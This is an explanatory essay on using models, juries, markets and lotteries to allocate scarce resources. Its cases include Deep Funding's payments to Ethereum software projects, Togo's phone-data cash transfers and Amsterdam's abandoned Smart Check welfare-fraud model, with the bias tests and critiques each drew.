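Several evaluators at "la Caixa" suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screen. The foundation refused, because about 30% of the proposals that reach its reviewers are still immature. It also ruled out a lottery after the reviewers had scored the proposals, because it relies on interviews to find the best projects. The first objection is strong, but it applies only to a lottery held before the review. The second depends on whether a different interview panel would have chosen the same winners, which the foundation could test by having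 two panels interview the same finalists.

### Randomizing a model's decisions

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that allocators who use algorithms to distribute scarce goods should often add some randomness. They give the moral argument for lotteries, that people with weaker claims still have claims, and two arguments that apply particularly to machines.

One reason to randomize is that a model's score is an estimate, and a strict ranking treats it as exact. The allocator should randomize more when the model is less certain, for example by giving two proposals almost equal chances if their scores are nearly the same and very unequal chances if they are far apart. The other reason is that funders sharing one model would all make the same mistakes, as employers can when they share a screening system. Suppose ten such funders instead each give proposals near the funding cutoff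 an independent 40% chance. A researcher whom the model wrongly places just below the cutoff, and who applies to all ten, then has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.6^10) of being accepted at least once.

If the small differences the model finds between proposals are real, a funder that randomizes will sometimes pass over a better proposal. Randomizing can also encourage people to submit more applications. If each acceptable proposal has a 25% chance, someone who has a language model write five of them has a 76% chance of winning at least once. Funders can prevent this by allowing one entry per person. A draw is also easy to rig unless the funder publishes its method in advance and lets outsiders verify the result.

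A lottery cannot fix a bad criterion either. If DOGE had drawn lots among the grants that ChatGPT flagged, some would have kept their funding, but the others would still have lost it for an unlawful reason.

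## Deep Funding and payment for past contributions

Research grants go to work that reviewers expect to be good. A funder can instead pay for work that people already use, and judge it by its record. Deep Funding does this for the open-source software behind the Ethereum blockchain network. Anyone can use open-source software for free, so the maintainers of a library that thousands of programs need may earn nothing from it.

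Buterin inspired Deep Funding and put up $250,000 for its first version in late 2024. According to *AI Agents and Public Goods* (Owocki, 2026), $170,000 of this was for projects and $80,000 for the people who built the best models. A model could be an AI system or a simple formula, but it had to propose a share of the money for every project. Human jurors compared some of the projects in pairs, and the models that best matched the jurors' answers determined the payments. *Distilled Human Judgment* compares the jury to a teacher who has time to grade only 100 of 1,000 assignments and uses those grades to choose a model to grade the other 900.

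### Dividing credit between projects

Deep Funding is based on the question of how much of the credit for one project belongs to another. This is narrower than the question of how much a project is worth to humanity, which nobody has a unit to measure. For example, the maintainer of a digital wallet can say whether the wallet relies more on an encryption library or on a date-formatting tool without putting a value on either.

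*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, divides the credit in stages. Ethereum's core projects first share 100% of the credit. Each core project then gets an originality score, which is the share it keeps for its own work, and the rest goes to its dependencies, the other software it uses. The Brave browser might score 0.2 because it is an adaptation of Chromium, while the programming language Solidity might score 0.8.

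Suppose a fund has $350,000 and a core project deserves 10% of the credit for Ethereum, or $35,000. If the project's originality score is 0.8, it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000 to its dependencies. A library with 30% of the credit among those dependencies gets $2,100.

### From comparisons to shares

Jurors say which of two projects is more valuable to Ethereum, and how many times more valuable. Their answers are often inconsistent. For example, a juror might say that A is worth 5 times B, B is worth 4 times C, and A is worth 10 times C, even though the first two answers imply that A is worth 20 times C.

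The usual solution is to take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and find the shares with the smallest total squared error:

error = (log of the proposed ratio − log of the juror's ratio)²

The juror's answers are inconsistent by a factor of 2. The best fit spreads this inconsistency equally over the three comparisons, so each ratio changes by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. The ratio of A to B falls from 5 to 4.0, B to C falls from 4 to 3.2, and A to C rises from 10 to 12.6. The table compares this solution with two other proposals, using natural logarithms.

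| Proposed shares for A, B and C | A ÷ B | B ÷ C | A ÷ C | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 16%, 4% | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 75%, 19%, 6% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 0.16 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.18 |

Yeung and colleagues report that Deep Funding's modeling contest used this squared-error rule, but its prediction market used a rule called Huber loss. Huber loss also squares small errors, but it increases only in proportion to large ones, so an extreme answer has less influence. If the threshold for a large error is 1, as in one contestant's code, both rules give the same shares in this example, because every error in the best fit is below 1.

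The squared-error rule and Huber loss can give very different results when one juror gives an extreme answer. Suppose two jurors say A is worth twice as much as B, and a third says 1,000 times as much. The squared-error rule makes A worth about 16 times as much as B and gives B 6% of the money. Huber loss with the same threshold makes A worth 3.3 times as much and gives B 23%. The jurors' answers are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the formula also decides how much B receives.

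### How much the jurors disagreed

The first phase collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in roughly nine months, according to Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed about which project was more valuable 40% of the time.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) gives more detail on 611 comparisons by 51 jurors between December 2024 and March 2025. It measures how often jurors agreed on pairs of projects that exactly two of them had compared. They chose the same winner in 63% of 60 pairs of Ethereum's core projects and in 89% of 28 pairs of dependencies, which range from essential libraries to minor utilities.

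Two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. If one project in each pair is better and each juror independently picks it three times out of four, two jurors will agree about 63% of the time. With only 60 pairs, even that is uncertain, because coin tosses would agree at least that often about 3% of the time. The jurors were much more reliable on dependencies, but most of the money goes to the core projects.

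The analysis also found that extra time rarely changed a juror's opinion of the core projects, and it recommends asking for more and faster judgments. But there were no correct answers to compare the judgments with, so the finding doesn't show that the quick opinions were right.

Jurors also gave very large multipliers, with a median of 5, but the shares that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold. Part of the gap could come from disagreement, since two jurors who say "5 times" in opposite directions average out to no difference. Some answers were still hard to take literally. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Ethereum programs, and after the fit Solidity received roughly 25% of all the funding. The app didn't show jurors how their answers would affect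 the payments.

### A new tool for jurors

Niemerg built a replacement called Verdict between October and December 2025. Jurors choose three projects they consider most valuable and get seven more at random, which they can swap. For each comparison, Verdict shows AI-written summaries of both projects and an AI recommendation with a multiplier. Jurors can skip pairs they don't feel qualified to judge.

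A list of suggested shares, which maintainers can correct, replaces pairwise comparisons of dependencies. An AI agent first searched the code of 98 core projects for the dependencies they actually used, which cut the number of possible links from 13,099 to 5,314. Maintainers typically corrected only four to seven entries. One maintainer gave a library more weight because of planned work that the AI system had no information about.

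Jurors liked the summaries most. The recommendations are riskier, because the jury is supposed to be an independent check on the models. Niemerg based the recommendations on weights by David Gasquez, who had won an earlier Gitcoin forecasting contest, and told the AI system to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. A juror who accepts the recommendation adds little information about the project and makes models similar to Gasquez's look more accurate. Hiding the recommendation from a random half of the jurors would show how much it influences them.

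The new tool didn't solve the shortage of jurors. Buterin publicized it, but only about 20 people completed the process in three months. The best data came from an organizer sitting down with maintainers one at a time. Niemerg now suggests funding a project only if someone connected with it completes an evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would be judging their own projects and competing ones.

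### Forecasting contests and a betting market

Gitcoin, an organization that runs funding rounds for open-source projects, tested whether models could predict a funding result not decided by an expert jury. In spring 2025, contestants had 36 hours to forecast how its GG23 round would divide about $1.5 million. They submitted eleven models and competed for $10,000 in prizes. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that Gasquez's winning model had a typical error of 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for random guessing.

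Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. The best models relied on how many donors a project had attracted before and how much each had given, so it would be fairer to compare them with a prediction that simply repeats earlier results. Predicting donations also isn't the same as measuring contribution. The retrospective suggests investigating projects that receive far more than a model predicts. This could catch fraud, but it would also cast suspicion on a new project that had suddenly become useful.

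Deep Funding itself ran a larger trial in late 2025, using about 700 comparisons of 45 core projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes two versions of the trial. In a contest with 30 entries, the winning model determined how the organizers divided the money. In a prediction market, people bet more than $10,000 on the shares the jury's comparisons would produce. Ten model builders received money to trade with, of whom five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organizers put about $44,000 into the market so that people could trade, and got back about $38,000.

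The next round, GG24, uses the market to divide $350,000 among 98 core projects and their dependencies. If traders think a project's share is too low, they buy it, which raises the price and the project's payment. They profit if the jury later agrees with them. When the organizers published their update, the leading project, a developer tool called Foundry, had 3.3%, or $11,550. One contestant's model gave Solidity about 37%, or $130,000. Contestants were still posting entries in November 2026.

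### Contribution or the jury's opinion

Yeung and colleagues accept that jurors may be biased. They write a juror's expected score for a project as its true share plus a bias:

expected score = w + b

A trader who knows b will bet on w + b, so the market will reproduce the bias. But if nobody knows who the jurors are, the argument goes, traders can't predict b and will do best by estimating w. The market could then be more accurate than the jury that settles the bets.

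This works only if the bias is unpredictable, and contestants can study hundreds of published comparisons from earlier jurors. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, describes ignoring outside evidence about the projects and fitting the jurors' comparisons and the scoring formula instead. A contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* scored projects by hand, then converted the scores into shares like this:

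share = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) for all projects

A project scoring 100 gets 1.12 times as much as one scoring 96 when T = 35, and 2.7 times as much when T = 4. The contestant kept lowering T because each reduction improved the contest score, and ended up giving Solidity 37% without needing any new information about what Solidity had contributed.

Expert opinion may still be the best evidence available. Programmers know things about a library that download counts don't show, and combining many opinions removes some of their random errors. But the jurors' question doesn't define value. Suppose a program would stop working if it lost either its encryption library or its database. If credit is measured by what would be lost without each component, both deserve 100%, for a total of 200%. The jurors have to make the shares add up to 100%, and two experts who agree on every fact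 about the software could divide the credit differently.

Gasquez's *Deep Funding* objects that nobody has said how to tell whether the final shares are good. In the pilot, the collection of documents proposing changes to Ethereum got a 30% share, which jurors themselves found unreasonable. Gasquez also asks why organizers who have enough jury comparisons don't use them directly to decide how much to pay each project. The market is more useful when there are too few comparisons, as with the thousands of dependencies that no juror will compare.

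### Gaming the graph and choosing the jury

Proxy gaming is a particular risk when code determines who gets paid, because developers control the code. A developer could call a friend's library from many parts of a program to make it look essential. Copying a library's code into one's own project would hide the dependency and make the project look more original. Splitting a project into several parts might attract several payments if jurors tend to rate everything about equally. Honest projects can also lose because of how they organize their code. Grow the Pie, a data service, keeps its code in three parts, and none qualified alone.

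The organizers expect trading losses to deter manipulation. If a project bids its originality score up to 100% and the jury says 80%, the project loses up to 20 cents on every $1 token it bought. But if it was due to receive $35,000, raising its score from 80% to 100% lets it keep another $7,000, which would more than cover a loss of a few hundred dollars on tokens. The losses will deter manipulation only if other traders bet heavily against the project, and they had placed just $1,500 in trades when the organizers published their update. Gitcoin's rules also allow an evaluator's judgment to replace the market price if there are signs of manipulation.

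That gives the people who control the jury a lot of power. Anyone with a registered Ethereum name can now submit comparisons, but a committee of three decides which ones count. Two members come from the Dev Tools Guild, which has projects competing for the money, and the third helps run the round. The organizers call this a stopgap and have asked for better ideas. They also added Deep Funding's own software to the list of projects eligible for payment.

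To choose the other candidates, a model picked 80 of 201 new applicants, and the organizers then removed some of those by hand. Jurors will not compare the 121 projects the model left out, so this round also has the selective labels problem.

The jury isn't asked how much each project needs the money, so a well-funded project can receive more than one whose only maintainer is about to quit. The graph also leaves out research papers and ideas borrowed from other software. The money goes to whoever controls a project now, even if someone else wrote the useful part and left.

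### Optimism's retroactive rewards

Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has paid for past work since 2021, on the grounds that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. In its third round, which ended in January 2024, it gave 30 million of its OP tokens, then worth around $100 million, to 501 projects.

About 150 selected voters decided on those rewards without using models. A vote is easier to explain to a disappointed applicant than a betting market's output, but nobody can carefully judge hundreds of projects. Pairwise's *Deep Funding*, by the makers of the first comparison tool, argues that voting on so many projects one by one favors those already well known.

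Optimism tried to reduce the burden on voters in its fourth round by having them vote on measures of impact, such as the transaction fees an app generated, and calculating rewards from those measures. This left voters with fewer decisions, but fees mostly reflect how busy an app is, and a library that prevents thefts might generate none. In 2025 Optimism went further and let voters choose among algorithms for rewarding developer tools.

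Retroactive payment also favors people who can afford to work before they are paid. Optimism originally proposed that investors could fund a project early in return for part of its later reward. The investors would have to predict which projects will prove useful, and a developer they turned down might never produce anything for the voters to judge.

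## Cash transfers in Togo and welfare checks in Amsterdam

Deep Funding doesn't consider need, but need is the main criterion for many public benefits. In 2020 the government of Togo used a model to find poor people to send cash to. In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tested a model that picked out welfare applications to investigate. The designers of both systems tested them for bias and compared them with other ways of choosing.

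### Finding poor people by satellite and phone

Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, more than half of whom live below the international poverty line. When Covid-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working in April 2020, the government launched Novissi, a program that paid cash through mobile phones. The government had no register of household incomes, and the last census, in 2011, hadn't collected data on wealth. But a recent voter register listed occupations, so the government began by paying informal workers in and around the capital, such as vendors and taxi drivers. About 510,000 people received roughly $10 every two weeks.

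The government and the charity GiveDirectly then extended Novissi to poor rural areas, where they had enough money for about 29% of the people who registered. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the two-stage method they developed to choose recipients.

The researchers first chose which areas to cover, using public estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometer square in Togo. A model trained on satellite images and household surveys from neighboring countries had produced these estimates. The researchers averaged them for each of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units, and the program covered the poorest 100.

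To choose people within those cantons, the researchers used records from Togo's two phone companies. The records showed when and where customers called, texted or exchanged mobile money, and who the other party was, but not what they said. The researchers turned these records into hundreds of features for each customer. They interviewed 8,915 customers by phone in September 2020 and trained a model to use the features to predict how poor each one was. They then used the model to score other customers, and the program paid those predicted to be poorest.

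The criterion was poverty, defined as low consumption. Measuring consumption properly takes a long interview about more than 200 goods and services, which wasn't feasible by phone. The survey instead asked about a dozen things, such as the family's possessions, and a formula turned the answers into an estimate of consumption. This is called a proxy means test. The formula explained about 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide, but a version made for rural areas explained only 17% there, so the "true" poverty in the rural results is itself a rough estimate.

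### Who the program missed

The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method of choosing 29% of people would have wrongly excluded. The national figures come from a simulation that used an earlier survey with full consumption data.

| Who gets the money | Poorest 100 cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| People the phone model rates poorest | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
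| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the capital | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| People with the lowest proxy means test scores | Not tested | 37% |
| People chosen at random | 70% | 71% |

Among 1,000 people in the rural cantons, 290 would belong to the poorest group. The phone model would reach about 136 of them, the prefecture rule 113 and a lottery 87. The model was the best method available for the rural program, but it missed more than half of the poorest group.

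The original rule for informal workers did worse than a lottery, partly because it was meant to help people who had lost work in the lockdown, and they weren't necessarily the poorest.

All these figures leave out people without phones, who couldn't receive the money however the program chose recipients. In the 2018–2019 survey, 65% of adults owned a phone, but in rural areas only 33% of women did, compared with 71% of men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model wasn't systematically more likely to exclude women by mistake. But they checked only households with a phone number on record, so they couldn't detect the larger disadvantage, which is that women are less likely to own a phone.

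Many others were never considered because they hadn't registered. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, so only about 29% of voters were registered. Among registered people in the phone survey, the model identified 61% of the poorest. If the poorest voters registered at the same rate as everyone else, the program reached about 18% of them, and even a perfect model would have reached only 29%. If there had been money to pay more people, easier registration could have helped more of the poor than a better algorithm.

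### Stale models, simple rules and universal payments

Phone habits and incomes change, so a model can go out of date quickly. Aiken and colleagues tested how a model trained on the earlier survey would have performed in 2020. The share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the phone model had gained over choosing recipients by area. Also, 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey hadn't been on the network in 2019, so phone records from that year wouldn't have covered them.

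Older methods also lose accuracy over time. In 2023 Emily Aiken, Tim Ohlenburg and Joshua Blumenstock studied proxy means tests in six countries and found that the tests' accuracy fell by a little under 2 percentage points a year. Governments often go five years or more without updating these tests.

Evidence from Afghanistan also suggests that phone data is most useful when nothing better is available. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) compares ways to identify ultra-poor households there, measuring how often each method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random household that is not. Random guessing would score 50%. Phone data scored 68%, compared with 73% for a list of household assets and 71% for measured consumption.

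In the Togo table, paying farm workers does slightly better than the phone model nationwide, though the difference could be due to chance. The rule needs no phone records, and anyone can understand it. It does worse in the poorest cantons, where so many people work on farms that the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

The same pattern appears when programs choose recipients by area. In a 2024 paper, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt used a mathematical model to compare predictions about individuals with simple averages for groups such as neighborhoods or schools. They found that individual predictions were worth using only when the groups were fairly equal and the budget was large. In Togo, the phone model beat the canton rule by 14 percentage points within the poorest cantons, but by only 2 points across the whole country, where places differ more.

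A government could also avoid choosing by paying everyone. Rural Novissi had about $4 million for 154,238 registered people, which is $26 each, or $89 each if it pays only 29% of them. Aiken and colleagues estimated the benefit with a standard formula in which money matters more to poorer people. They set it so that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. By this measure, every targeting method did more good than a universal payment, provided the program chose a suitable number of recipients. The calculation doesn't count what a universal payment would save on surveys and data, and a formula that gave less weight to the poorest would narrow the gap.

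### Looking for mistakes in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit the home unannounced. An investigation can delay payments. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with real problems and save €2.4 million a year. Officials were aware of the risks. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

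Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check together. Their main article appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back the totals.

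Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies for ethnicity such as postal codes. It also chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, a flag was only advice. One employee would check whether the application needed investigating, another would investigate it and a third would make the final decision.

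The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. An application could get the label for an honest mistake as well as for a lie, so the label was a poor measure of dishonesty.

The past cases were also unusual, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that more than 50% of them were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a feature is three times as common among applications that deserve investigation as among those that don't. In training data split evenly between the two, an application with that feature has a 75% chance of deserving investigation. If 7% of all applications deserve investigation,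 the chance among all applications with that feature is only about 18%. A model that learned the 75% figure would flag far too many people.

### Bias tests and reweighting

The first tests, in 2022, showed that the model was biased against migrants and men. The table gives four ways of comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
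| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure. Such measures conflict when base rates differ, so the city had to choose one. It chose wrong flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

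The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city gave some past cases more weight than others. Suppose the data has 100 applicants with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 with Western nationalities, 40 of them worth investigating. If each of the 60 non-Western applicants worth investigating counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 counts as 1.25, both groups total 50. Reversing the weights for the Western applicants also gives two groups of 50. A feature that only indicates nationality then no longer helps the model predict who needs investigating.

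After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities at almost equal rates. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table grew, and so did a bias against full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

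### The welfare clients' objections and the live pilot

In late 2021, Amsterdam began consulting its Participation Council, a 15-member group of welfare recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but opposed the whole project. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Better bias tests couldn't resolve that objection, because it was about whether the city should treat every applicant as a possible suspect.

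Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot of Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

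The model probably flagged too many applications because the score needed for a flag was too low for ordinary applications, and the city could have raised it. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 18% of the women. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The project team wanted another year of testing, which might have settled the question, but more people would have faced needless investigations in the meantime.

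Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. The Algorithm Register, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than a staff member at judging which applications need investigating.

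### What mistakes cost the people affected

Novissi screened for need, while Smart Check screened for signs that an applicant might not be trustworthy, so the same kind of mistake had very different effects.

| | Togo | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects the wrong person | Someone less poor gets cash | An applicant who did nothing wrong faces an investigation |
| Model misses the right person | Someone very poor gets nothing | The city may pay someone who isn't entitled, and later demand the money back |

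Selecting the wrong person in Togo mostly harmed whoever could have had the money instead, while in Amsterdam it directly harmed the person selected. A model that is wrong half the time may therefore be acceptable for handing out emergency cash but not for deciding whose home to inspect.

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such an algorithm could use similar data, and many of its mistakes would result in nothing worse than an unnecessary letter.

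### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that predictive optimization should be considered illegitimate unless developers can show otherwise. They define it as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including Upstart's lending model and COMPAS. They report at least partial evidence that all eight share seven flaws. The table shows how these flaws apply to the Togo and Amsterdam systems.

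| Flaw | Togo | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Cash directly helps people who are poor | An investigation may not be the best response to a mistake on a form |
| The target isn't what really matters | A short interview stood in for consumption | Investigators' past judgments stood in for wrongful claims |
| The training data doesn't match the people scored | A new survey in the same areas kept the difference small | The model learned from cases that caseworkers already suspected |
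| Social outcomes are hard to predict | The model missed 53% of the poorest | The model was hardly better than caseworkers |
| Errors differ between groups | Differences were small among phone owners | The bias changed direction |
| Proper appeals use up the time saved | Hundreds of phone features make a score hard to dispute | Staff had to check each flag |
| People adapt to the rule | The phone records predated registration | The city published the kinds of data it used |

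Neither system fits the definition exactly. Novissi's model estimated how poor people already were, and Smart Check predicted what an investigator would find in an application already submitted. Most of the flaws still apply, which suggests that they depend less on predicting the future than the definition implies.

In 2015, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors defended prediction by comparing some policy decisions to deciding whether to take an umbrella. You only need to know whether it will rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. Novissi comes close, because it paid people because they were poor, and paying them didn't change who had been poor beforehand. Smart Check doesn't, because the city also needed to know whether investigating someone would do more good than phoning them to correct a mistake.

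Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction on the grounds that ordinary bureaucratic rules are often crude and that officials rarely test them. Wang and colleagues answer that officials can test rules too, and that simple formulas are often about as accurate as machine learning. Togo provides evidence for both sides. The rule for informal workers was worse than a lottery at finding the poorest people, but once researchers had data on how much people in each occupation consumed, they could write a rule for farm workers that matched the phone model nationwide.

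The argument about the burden of proof is stronger than the general presumption against these systems. Aiken and colleagues compared their model with the other methods Togo could have used and showed that it missed fewer poor people in the rural program. Amsterdam tested Smart Check similarly and abandoned it when it failed. But if only software has to pass such a test, biased human decisions continue by default. Amsterdam has postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

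### Better predictions or a larger budget

Even a model that passes these tests may not be the best use of money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the benefit of predicting more accurately with the benefit of reaching more people. Write α for the share of people a program can reach, β for the share who count as worst-off, and ρ for the correlation between predicted and actual welfare. If both follow bell curves in the standard way, then:

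share of the worst-off reached = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) ÷ β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cut-off on a bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that someone falls below both cut-offs, which means they are among the worst-off and the program selects them.

In rural Togo, α and β were both 29%, and the phone model's correlation with the proxy means test was 0.41. The formula gives 47%, the same share the researchers measured. The table shows two ways to improve on this. Better prediction here means the model explains 27% of the variation in poverty instead of 17%.

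| | People paid (α) | Correlation (ρ) | Poorest people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 29% | 0.41 | 47% |
| Better prediction | 29% | 0.52 | 52% |
| More recipients | 39% | 0.41 | 59% |

Paying more people helps a little over twice as much as improving prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call this comparison the prediction-access ratio, which Perdomo introduced in 2024. They find that for typical programs, a small increase in capacity usually helps more than an equally small increase in the share of variation the model explains. Better prediction helps most when a model is almost useless or almost perfect.

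The ratio doesn't include costs. Paying another 10% of registered people in Togo the same amount would cost about $1.4 million, so improving prediction would be the better investment if it cost less than roughly $650,000. The government could instead spread the same $4 million over more people, but each payment would shrink by about a quarter.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model to predict who would be unemployed longest, so that an employment office could offer them help early. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. To reach three quarters of the 15% of jobseekers most at risk, the office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer at-risk people, and caseworkers could easily explain it.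 An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people.

This reasoning assumes that selecting someone by mistake does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job counseling, but less so for cash, which runs out. The assumption fails for Smart Check, because greater capacity would have meant investigating more innocent people. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, recalls discussing spending the money instead on more staff to contact residents in person.
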